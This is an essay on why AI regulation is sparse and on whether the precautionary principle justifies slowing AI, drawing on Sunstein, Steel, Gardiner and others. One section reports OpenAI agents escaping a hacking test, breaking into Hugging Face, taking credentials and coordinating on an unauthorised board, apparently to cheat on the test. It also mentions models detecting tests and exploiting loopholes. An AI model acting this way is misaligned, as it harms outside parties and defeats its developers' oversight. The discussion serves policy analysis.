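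Competition explains the speed of releases fairly well, but not why there are so few rules, because a company that fears losing ground to careless rivals has good reason to want a law that binds them too.

Competition and culture are also linked. Huang and Isaac report that safety-minded people at the leading labs often justify their work by saying that progress is inevitable and that they are the best people to do it safely. Barbrook and Cameron saw the same belief in inevitable technological progress in 1990s California. The belief is partly true because the labs have real rivals, but it also becomes truer when every lab acts on it. Unlike the people premise 1 describes, these researchers regard the risk as grave and go ahead because they expect that someone else would if they didn't.

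### Money, China and slow legislatures

If lobbying were the main cause, the law would follow the wishes of the largest companies and ignore the voters. Voters want more AI regulation than they have, and in the spring of 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year halt to enforcing state AI laws, which would have suited the industry. But by September 2026 several of the largest developers were asking the federal government for rules, and they got a voluntary accord. Perhaps money mattered less than critics suppose, or perhaps Nvidia, Meta and their allies had more influence than those developers. The developers may also have asked for less in private than in public. To tell these possibilities apart, one would need to know what each company's lobbyists requested and what the companies spent.

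There is better evidence that the rivalry with China explains the lack of rules. If it were the main cause, officials would cite it and would refuse to regulate even when companies asked them to, and both have happened. John Cornyn, a Republican senator, said that developers were free to slow down but that competitors and "our nation's adversaries" would not. Trump said that only people in China were happy about the calls for AI rules, according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026).

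One would also expect officials to become more willing to regulate as China accepted limits. In late September the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said afterwards, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." That sounds like someone who is protecting a lead and would not want both countries to slow down even if they could. China's government also regulates AI, so being in a race doesn't prevent a country from having rules. In June the US government made Anthropic withdraw two of the best American models, which it probably would not have done if it cared only about winning.

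Amodei has offered slowness as another explanation. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. If slowness were the main problem, most lawmakers would roughly agree on what to do and a bill would be making its way through Congress. But in mid-September, Garekar found that congressional leaders said something should be done but lacked firm plans or the will to regulate. House Speaker Mike Johnson worried that lawmakers sometimes respond with too many rules. Slowness also can't explain why Trump removed the existing order within weeks.

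### If people simply disagree about the danger

Perhaps there are few rules because many of the people in charge sincerely think that AI isn't very dangerous. If so, people's views on regulation should depend on how risky they think AI is, wherever they work, and should change with new evidence. Trump and Huang fit this pattern. Huang, who says there is a "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030, opposes new laws, while Amodei, who expects something close to catastrophe from careless development, wants them. OpenAI also fits, since it hardened its position after its own agents broke out.

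These estimates also match the interests of the people who make them. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models. Stock prices fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay, when investors had had the weekend to think about a slowdown that could reduce demand for chips and data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead, and rules that slow everyone might help them stay there. Nobody can tell from public statements whether a chief executive's estimate of the risk came before his interest in it.

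Zuckerberg accepts that AI models can cause harm, but thinks companies already have enough reason to prevent it, because they fear lawsuits and because customers will prefer AI they can trust. His position doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so people who agree about how dangerous AI is could still disagree about whether he is right.

President Trump's views are probably the largest single reason for the lack of federal rules since 2025. He says that the danger of AI is a hoax and that America must beat China, and he acted on those views when he revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight. The industry had much the same culture under Biden, so the change is hard to explain by culture. But Congress didn't pass a comprehensive law under Biden either, so Trump can't be the whole explanation. The old presumption that government should keep out of new technology may account for some of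 the rest.

### Why the cause doesn't settle the argument

Even if culture completely explained the lack of rules, that would not show that AI needs more of them, because the case for slowing deployment rests on the other premises. Inferring a need for rules from the culture alone is an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by how people came to believe it.

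In September, opponents of a slowdown made the same mistake in reverse. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" and said they faced huge legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Huang suggested that the labs were playing up security problems because they planned to sell security products. Both might be right about the motives, but a company can profit from warning about a risk that is real.

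Trump and Sacks disagreed about how regulation would affect the leading companies. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and concluded that the whole thing was a hoax. Sacks thought the rules would protect the leading companies from newer ones. If Trump is right about the effect of the rules, the companies were arguing against their own interests, which should make their warning more credible.

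Motives matter when someone asks to be taken at their word. Amodei's forecast about the next 6 to 12 months rests largely on his own judgement and what he knows from inside Anthropic, so his financial interest is a good reason to discount it until independent people have checked it. That reason doesn't apply to the July attack, because Hugging Face was the victim and doesn't need OpenAI or Anthropic to tell it what happened.

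The history of a policy can also weaken an argument for keeping it. If Congress left AI alone because of lobbying, habit or the rivalry with China, then its inaction is not evidence that AI is safe or that it is dangerous. That would undercut the argument that Congress would have regulated AI by now if it were really dangerous.

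## What is not known about AI risk

People in this debate use "uncertain" for three different situations, and AI involves all three. Under risk in the strict sense, they know the possible outcomes and roughly how often each occurs. Under uncertainty, the subject of premise 2, they know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities for them. Under ignorance, they don't know all the possible outcomes.

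An AI system's error rate is a risk in the strict sense once it has been properly measured. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, had tested it and found it accurate, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One reason was that the tool's input during testing included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A hospital that knows a tool misses two in three cases can decide whether to use it. Until somebody checked, Epic's figure looked like a known risk, but it was wrong.

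The chance of a large AI-aided attack is uncertain. Experts know roughly what a biological attack requires (information, materials, equipment and practical skill), but they have no record of AI-aided cases from which to estimate how likely one is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A risk that can't be ruled out could be anywhere from one in ten to one in a million.

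Ignorance concerns failures nobody has thought of, so examples can be identified only in hindsight. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, evidently didn't expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and it behaved bizarrely in longer ones. They failed to consider this possibility at all, rather than underestimating its probability. More testing helps less with finding such failures than with measuring error rates, because testers mostly look for failures they can imagine.

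### What the experts' estimates are worth

Many people have estimated the probability of the worst outcome anyway. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their answers with those of a Harvard University audience that answered an adapted version of the question. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The table shows these results alongside some well-known individual estimates.

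| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | The same, with a note about AI advancing "unimpeded" | Median in the 40–60% band, mean 50.5% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | Same as the AI researchers | 10% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
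| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | "Doom", which people define differently | Over 95% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | "Doom" | 99.9% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of the gap between their answers and the researchers'. The language models' 10% adds little evidence, because models learn from what people have written and their developers then adjust how they answer.

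Even the researchers' figure depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. The mean is three times higher because a minority gave very high answers. The wording of the question matters too. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper arguing for a treaty, 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. But they were asked to assume that AI can outperform humans at every task. Someone who doubts that such AI will ever exist could answer 30% to that question and 1% to the one in the table.

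*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many experts never say what period their estimate covers. A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 is much more alarming than a 10% chance by 2200.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability comes either from many similar past events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. The estimates of AI catastrophe are personal judgements because neither exists. This objection applies equally to low and high estimates, so Huang's "0% chance" that the world will end in 2030 has no better foundation than Yampolskiy's 99.9%.

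In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) defends rough estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction. Tokson breaks extinction into steps: somebody builds AI far more capable than people, its goals conflict with theirs, and it displaces them. Tokson argues that experts can estimate the probability of each step from precedents, such as AI systems that have already misbehaved and species that humans have wiped out, and then multiply the probabilities.

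This is a fair reply to the charge that experts make up their numbers, but it also helps explain why the numbers are so far apart. Suppose one person gives each of the three steps a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and another gives each 80%. The first person's overall estimate is 0.8% and the second's is 51%. They differ by a factor of 4 at each step and 64 overall, and the precedents are not similar enough to show who is right.

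So the estimates are weak evidence of how large the danger is, but better evidence that it isn't negligible, since half of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 question gave 5% or more. Tokson writes that a majority of experts gave at least 10%, while the treaty paper puts that share at 38%. The figures may differ because the 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

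Lawmakers have to decide what to do before anyone has better estimates of AI risk. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on advice from over 100 experts, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Lawmakers who act early on limited evidence may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. The report makes no policy recommendations.

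The evidence is also getting harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Findings go out of date quickly. In February 2026 they reported that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July, hundreds of agents were carrying out a cyberattack that lasted six days.

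There is a serious case for wanting evidence first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that it would help criminals hide their messages. The government also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials correctly predicted that criminals would use it but did not foresee how much everyone else would need it.

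Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as an expert's hunch about extinction. On this view, precaution is sometimes justified, but it needs a stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened.

Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetically modified organisms without exact probabilities, though he concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these. He also accepts that a particular rule might be a mistake because it would cost too much in lost benefits. His point is that uncertainty alone doesn't show this. (He would choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a decision rule called maximin, which has its own critics.)

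A demand for evidence can also favour inaction because AI companies run most of the relevant tests and see most of the failures, and bad news can hurt their sales. Lawmakers may wait a long time for proof that companies have no duty to provide, and even a legal duty to report may not be enough. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that limits in the European law could let serious incidents go unreported.

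Governments can, however, act to produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, asks policymakers to set up systems for frontier developers to report their findings. A reporting rule costs little, and lawmakers can justify it without knowing whether the danger is 1% or 50%. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay, warns that deep uncertainty tempts governments to put off acting altogether. Reporting rules are probably the easiest step to take despite that uncertainty.

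### Preparing for harm that nobody can predict

Narayanan and Kapoor agree about reporting, and their approach to policy is designed for uncertainty. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it may transform the economy as electricity did, but over decades and with people in control. Electric generators were in use for nearly 40 years before factories became much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings around the new power source. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, so society should have time to adapt.

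"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, acknowledges that its view of AI could be wrong, and the best part of its argument allows for that. Since nobody can calculate the odds, it argues, governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are false. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies fails this test, though it may help if AI is dangerous and the restrictions hold. If a model leaks, or someone finds a cheap way to train one, a society that relied on restrictions has few other defences. Many products would also depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

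Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request. Governments can help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix weaknesses in their software, and can protect whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, for example by funding research on how criminals actually use AI. They say remarkably little is known about this.

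A later guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that resilience also protects better against unknown risks than prediction does. A hospital that can work on paper for a week will survive a computer failure that nobody foresaw.

They find the history of computer security encouraging. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used these tools too, and knew their own systems better than attackers did. They admit that the transition was rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

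Much of this advice is sound whichever side is right about AI, but three difficulties remain. First, the slow spread of technology mainly protects society against disruption by legitimate users. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a factory before using AI to do harm.

Second, resilience takes time to build, and they describe governments' record on it as underwhelming. That is a reason to release some models more slowly, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they doubt that holding models back would gain more than a few months, because other developers catch up. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos suggests that even a couple of months can be useful.

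Third, resilience works only if enough of society survives to recover. It can't help after extinction, and it helps little if people permanently lose control of events. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such outcomes as implausible and expect AI to change gradually enough for people to see trouble coming. But that is also a forecast without a reference class, and they can't put a probability on it any better than the people they criticise can.

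### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This gave researchers some evidence about whether trouble would be visible in advance. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers considered the escape the first real-world case of AI escaping its developer's control.

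Early accounts suggested that one or two AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent research institute, later found that about 700 had done so over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

Quartz (2026) reported that the agents got into internal datasets and credentials. They hurt nobody, and Amodei, who uses the incident to argue for slowing down, calls the economic damage "minimal". Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

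Since July, one can no longer reasonably doubt that AI agents would attack an outside company without being asked to. OpenAI at first treated the episode mainly as a security failure, but it now says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. A company has little reason to say this about its own product unless it is true, though it may also prefer to describe the problem as a scientific puzzle rather than as carelessness.

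Carelessness contributed to the attack. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that known safeguards outside the model would have prevented it. They also wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release, during development and testing.

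Sceptics can point out that the circumstances were unusual, since the agents were taking a hacking test and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, finds some comfort in the fact that the agents had not invented a goal of their own and were only trying to cheat on a test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that safety researchers had always expected the problem to look like this, with an AI pursuing the task it was given by means nobody wanted. Both are right about the facts, but the agents' motive makes little difference to a company whose credentials have been stolen. Marcus also expects more incidents, because the safeguards on public products are probably leaky too.

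An article in Lawfare argues that OpenAI did not stage the attack but used it to publicize how powerful its models are, a pattern the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". This is a good reason to distrust the language OpenAI uses to describe the attack, but a weaker reason to doubt the attack's scale, which METR investigated independently.

The incident's implications for larger harms are much less clear. Amodei has warned that such agents could soon take over the internet, and Booth writes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Both claims are plausible, but they depend on things the incident can't show, such as whether developers will fix the misalignment before the next models are much more capable, and whether defenders will improve as fast as attackers.

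A single escape is not enough to estimate how often agents escape. A researcher would also need to know how many similar tests had passed without an escape, and how closely people had watched those tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the incident supports their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. This is the best reassurance available, but it is based only on the cases that people have found. Two earlier incidents, at the software repository RubyGems in May and at an Australian government health portal in June, became known only later, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If some agents are better at hiding, their incidents are the most likely to be missing from the record.

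Even so, the episode moved Narayanan and Kapoor somewhat closer to the people they had been arguing with. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies organise themselves, which they call a key way to "pace the frontier" and end the industry's "move fast and break things" attitude.

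## The precautionary principle and its critics

Under Premise 4, people should wait when severe harm is possible and waiting has few downsides. This is a mild variant of the precautionary principle, which has more than 20 formulations. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) traces the idea to West Germany in the 1970s, where it developed in response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. The formulations differ in what triggers them, who bears the burden of proof, and how much proof is required. A government could follow some of them and still approve nearly every AI model, while others would have kept every model off the market.

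### From Rio to a ban by default

Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. They can still decide that a particular measure would cost too much.

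In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed a stronger statement at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. They called for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also wanted whoever proposes an activity to bear the burden of proof, rather than the public. The fuller text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also requires the process to be "open, informed and democratic" and to examine alternatives, so the signatories weren't asking for automatic bans.

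Under the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, when people don't fully understand the possible bad effects of activities, "the activities should not proceed". In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee that the precautionary principle forbids such activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that, taken literally, this requires 100% certainty, more than an American court needs to convict someone of murder.

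| Version | What sets it off | Who must prove what | Do costs count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Unassigned | Yes |
| Wingspread, 1998 | A threat of harm to health or the environment | The proponent, to an unstated standard | Unstated |
| Blackwelder, 2002 | An uncertain risk of significant damage | The proponent, that no damage will occur | No |
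| Premise 4 | Possible severe harm | Unassigned | Yes, waiting must be cheap |

Under the Rio wording, officials could not refuse to require safety tests for a frontier model just because nobody had shown it was dangerous. Under the Wingspread wording, the company would have to make the case for releasing it. Under Blackwelder's, no frontier model could ever be released, because nobody can prove that a system that answers almost any question will never help cause serious damage.

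Principle 15 is about the environment, but lawyers have applied the idea more widely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that the principle now extends to public health and to dangerous technologies generally, and so could in theory require rules to address AI's threat to human existence. It accuses opponents of regulation of using unsettled science to ignore calls for action, an excuse that Principle 15 rules out.

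### Sunstein's objection

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) accepts the Rio version. People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down, and governments can sensibly take similar precautions. He objects to versions that require regulation whenever a risk is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the rules are expensive. He thinks these versions forbid every option, including doing nothing.

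A regulation can cause harm in at least three ways. It may deprive people of something good, as when slow drug approval leaves patients untreated. It may push people towards a substitute that is also dangerous, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. It also costs money, which can make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. If the precautionary principle forbids any step that carries a small risk of serious harm, it forbids the regulation too.

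Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how the precautionary principle can rule out every option. In the worst case, keeping the old limit of 50 parts per billion would have caused over 100 deaths a year. Lowering it to 10 would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Some researchers estimate that one person dies for every $7 million that regulation costs, because it makes people poorer. If they are right, the stricter limit could itself have killed nearly 30 people a year. Others put the figure at $50 million, which would mean four deaths, and the link itself is disputed. But if speculative evidence is enough to invoke the principle, speculative deaths under either limit are grounds for rejecting it.

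A strong precautionary principle forbids both releasing Anthropic's Mythos model and withholding it. Releasing it risked giving criminals a powerful tool for breaking into computers, while withholding it risked leaving thousands of flaws in hospitals' and banks' software for someone else to find.

Sunstein suspects that precautionary rules seem workable only because people look at one side of the problem. *AI Ethics*, a teaching resource from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, connects his explanation to AI. People dislike losses more than they enjoy equal gains, so they notice the harm a technology might do and overlook the benefits they would lose by restricting it.

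In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) wrote that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all". This objection is sound, but it doesn't justify releasing every AI system either. Arguing for release still requires comparing the harms of release with the harms of delay.

### Making the precaution fit the threat

Critics of the precautionary principle argue that its weak versions are true but trivial and its strong versions contradict themselves. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the dilemma objection. One common response is to ignore dangers that lack some minimum level of evidence. Steel replies that the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the precaution's own side effects meets that minimum. Another response is to count only the danger under discussion, so that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics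 to prevent infection needn't consider resistant bacteria. But Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect.

His answer is proportionality, which consists of two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency favors the cheaper of the precautions that pass the first test. Each version combines a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy, and people can adjust all three to suit the case.

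Suppose the harm is "any irreversible harm" and the remedy is a six-month delay to test an AI model. Death is irreversible, and delaying a model that helps to find cures could lead to deaths. This version of the principle therefore also counts against the delay, so it fails the consistency test. Now suppose the harm is a catastrophe that threatens civilisation. There is some evidence that frontier models could contribute to one, and much less evidence that a six-month delay could, unless one thinks a hostile country would use the time to take a decisive lead. Without that assumption, the delay passes the consistency test. The efficiency test is then whether a less burdensome measure would work as well, such as a restricted release to partners who repair software.

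Steel's tests give guidance, but the answer depends on which harms one counts. Someone worried about cancer deaths will choose a different threshold of harm from someone worried about extinction, and neither is making a logical mistake.

Steel also denies that the weak version is trivial. He treats it as a constraint on other decision rules, excluding any that let scientific uncertainty block action. This excludes Thierer's demand that critics first use risk analysis to show a danger, at least where nobody can calculate the risk.

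### When to plan for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that precaution should rest on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024) retells his example in *‘We simply do not know’*. Option A gets you either $100 or a bullet. Option B gets you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice, because the worst it can bring is a slap on the wrist, whereas A could get you shot. If you knew the chance of the bullet was one in ten million, you might well choose A.

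The political philosopher John Rawls thought the rule suited only circumstances in which nobody can give reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains he gives up, and the other options have outcomes he could hardly accept. Gardiner adopted these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. In Steel's summary, the precaution must also be sure to avert the catastrophe. Premise 4 is close to Gardiner's rule, so his conditions are also a good test of the critics' argument.

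The lack of reliable probabilities is the easiest condition to grant, at least for the largest dangers. Sunstein thinks nobody has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he thinks complete uncertainty is rare, because people can often place a probability within a range. For everyday products, people can often measure the error rates, as hospitals eventually did with the sepsis tool.

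Maximin is further limited to cases where the worst outcome is unacceptable. Extinction or a permanent loss of human control certainly qualifies. A chatbot that flatters users can gravely harm a few of them, but society could accept some risk of that, as it does with cars. Maximin is therefore of no use for most AI products.

Experts disagree about whether the catastrophe is realistic. Half of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave it a probability of at least 5%, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it implausible. The condition is also awkward because calling a scenario realistic means judging that its probability is not too low, which requires a rough probability that, under the first condition, is not available.

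The condition about gains fails for a ban or a very long delay. Sunstein writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". The condition may hold for a delay of a few months to one frontier model, because most of the gains would still arrive later. How much people lose by waiting depends on how urgent the gains are.

The requirement that precaution should work is the hardest to meet for AI. If one company or country slows down and a rival builds the dangerous system anyway, the worst outcome is the same as before. Maximin considers only how bad the worst outcome is, not how likely it is. So even if slowing made a catastrophe much less likely, maximin would give no reason to slow unless doing so ruled out the catastrophe altogether. Tokson argues that maximin justifies a rule that "reduces a meaningful catastrophic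 risk". That is a sensible aim, but anyone who values a smaller chance of catastrophe is weighing probabilities, however roughly, and is no longer using maximin.

Together, the conditions don't support applying maximin to AI in general. They come closest to supporting it for a short, enforceable, international delay to the most capable models, which is also the measure governments would find hardest to agree on.

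Sunstein and Steel object that when all of Gardiner's conditions hold, the choice is so easy that almost any rule would recommend the precaution. People need help with the choice when precaution means giving up a lot, and Gardiner's conditions exclude those cases. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, goes further and argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In the 2024 article, he gives a reason against using it generally. A society that faced 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and spent whatever it took to remove the first, might have nothing left for a merely terrible hazard with a 90% chance of happening. Yet he concludes there that strong protective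 measures are reasonable against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability if it would be unwise to wait and learn, and he names AI as an example. "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it," he writes. This is a significant concession from Sunstein, who made the paralysis objection, and it shows that he never opposed precaution as such.

### Is ruin different?

Some defenders of the precautionary principle would apply it only to harm that allows no recovery. *Risky Business*, a blog post from the London School of Economics, reserves the principle for total and irreversible ruin such as extinction. It leaves local harms to ordinary risk management, since people know most of the variables in those cases, or at least how bad things could get.

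A repeated gamble illustrates the argument. Suppose you take a bet once a year that usually pays well but has a 1% chance of ruining you. Your chance of surviving a hundred years is only about 37% (0.99^100). The average yearly payoff may look excellent, but ruin ends the betting, so later winnings can't make up for it. A company that releases hundreds of products can learn from the ones that fail, as long as no failure prevents it from releasing more.

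The distinction between ordinary risk and ruin separates AI products better than maximin does. The flattering chatbot was an ordinary risk, because its harm was limited and OpenAI could withdraw it. A system that might escape control and copy itself across the internet could belong with ruin. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Bronwyn Howell (2024) argues that rules can't prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI. This is a good argument about chatbots, but it doesn't apply to a disaster that leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

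A possible reply is that slowing AI could also lead to ruin, since AI might one day help to deflect an asteroid or stop an exceptionally lethal pandemic. If slowing AI and deploying it carry the same kind of danger, the precautionary principle again leads to the paralysis Sunstein described, unless one compares the probabilities.

One could still try to put catastrophe first by always rejecting the option more likely to lead to one. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends earlier proofs by the philosopher Martin Peterson to show that a formal version of this rule conflicts with the modest idea that making a bad result less likely is an improvement. Suppose two ways of releasing a medical AI are equally likely to end in catastrophe, but one is more likely to speed up cancer diagnosis. Under the rule, neither is worse because their chances of catastrophe are equal,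 though it is common sense to prefer the one more likely to help patients.

Stewart notes that a supporter could drop the part of the rule about equal chances and use ordinary benefits to break ties. But the rule would still reject a cure for cancer if the cure raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, which few people would accept. It seems better to give avoiding catastrophe great weight but not absolute priority.

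### Precaution against innovation in the AI debate

Law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) make a detailed case for precaution in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They want officials to review AI systems during design, training and testing as well as before deployment, and suggest that companies might need a licence to develop a new system. They cite an OpenAI training run in which somebody accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, so the model learned to maximise human disapproval. Checking products only after release would be too late for errors that can't be fixed by then.

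They expect the objection that precaution would lose AI's enormous benefits, and give four replies. First, many of the benefits bring harms, as when growth comes from replacing workers, and regulation need not be a ban. Second, avoiding extinction can be worth losing even enormous gains, because human life is already very valuable and people will keep inventing things without super-capable AI. Third, governments could relax the rules if an asteroid or a plague made AI urgent. Fourth, they think there is a moral duty to err on the side of caution, since future generations can always choose to speed up.

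The four replies vary in strength. The first works only for some benefits, since a model that finds cancer early doesn't seem to bring a large harm with it. The reply about emergencies assumes that a capable system could be ready in time, and Arbel and colleagues admit that it might not be. They answer that a slightly better chance against unknown emergencies can't justify having no rules, which is fair but doesn't justify very strict ones. The point about future generations is the strongest, because a society can reverse a mistaken slowdown but not its own extinction. But the deaths of patients during the slowdown would be irreversible too.

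Thierer, a critic of the precautionary principle, describes a choice between the red light of precaution and the green light of permissionless innovation, with many hybrids in between, on the Technology Liberation Front blog. The R Street Institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* endorses his view and argues that precaution would treat new AI as "presumed guilty until proven innocent". It calls a California bill on frontier models egregiously bad, while Tokson thought a California bill imposing basic safety requirements was "a small step in the right direction".

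The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2019 that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's "concrete benefits". Kaivanto quotes the phrase and calls the foundation's position a mirror image of the strongest form of the precautionary principle. The comparison is fair, because the benefits of future models are as speculative as their harms. Both sides are tempted to demand evidence for the outcomes they dislike and take the others for granted.

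Europe has tried to combine precaution with support for innovation. Since 2013 an industry group has promoted an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions should fully assess and address how each proposed law would affect innovation. Critics see this as a way for lobbyists to neutralise precaution. The European Commission adopted a softer version, which asks lawmakers to create good conditions for innovation, but EU law still has no agreed definition of the principle. In its weak form, the principle only requires lawmakers to count what society loses from a restriction. The Rio version of the precautionary principle already requires this, because it calls only for cost-effective measures.

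The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under supervision for a limited time before selling it. Officials can then learn about the dangers while few people are exposed to them. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports that critics say precaution has a "paralysing effect", but argues that the tension between precaution and innovation can be at least partly overcome.

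### False alarms and misses

Where the burden of proof should lie depends on which mistake is worse. "Guilty until proven innocent" sounds unfair because courts presume innocence, and they do so because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. For a new heart drug or aeroplane, most people think approving an unsafe product is worse than holding back a safe one, so they want proof of safety first.

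Kaivanto makes this exact using signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from unreliable evidence. A smoke alarm can go off when there is no fire (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is one (a miss). Making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms, so its designer has to decide how bad each mistake is. For AI, restricting a system that would have been harmless is a false alarm, and allowing one that turns out to be harmful is a miss.

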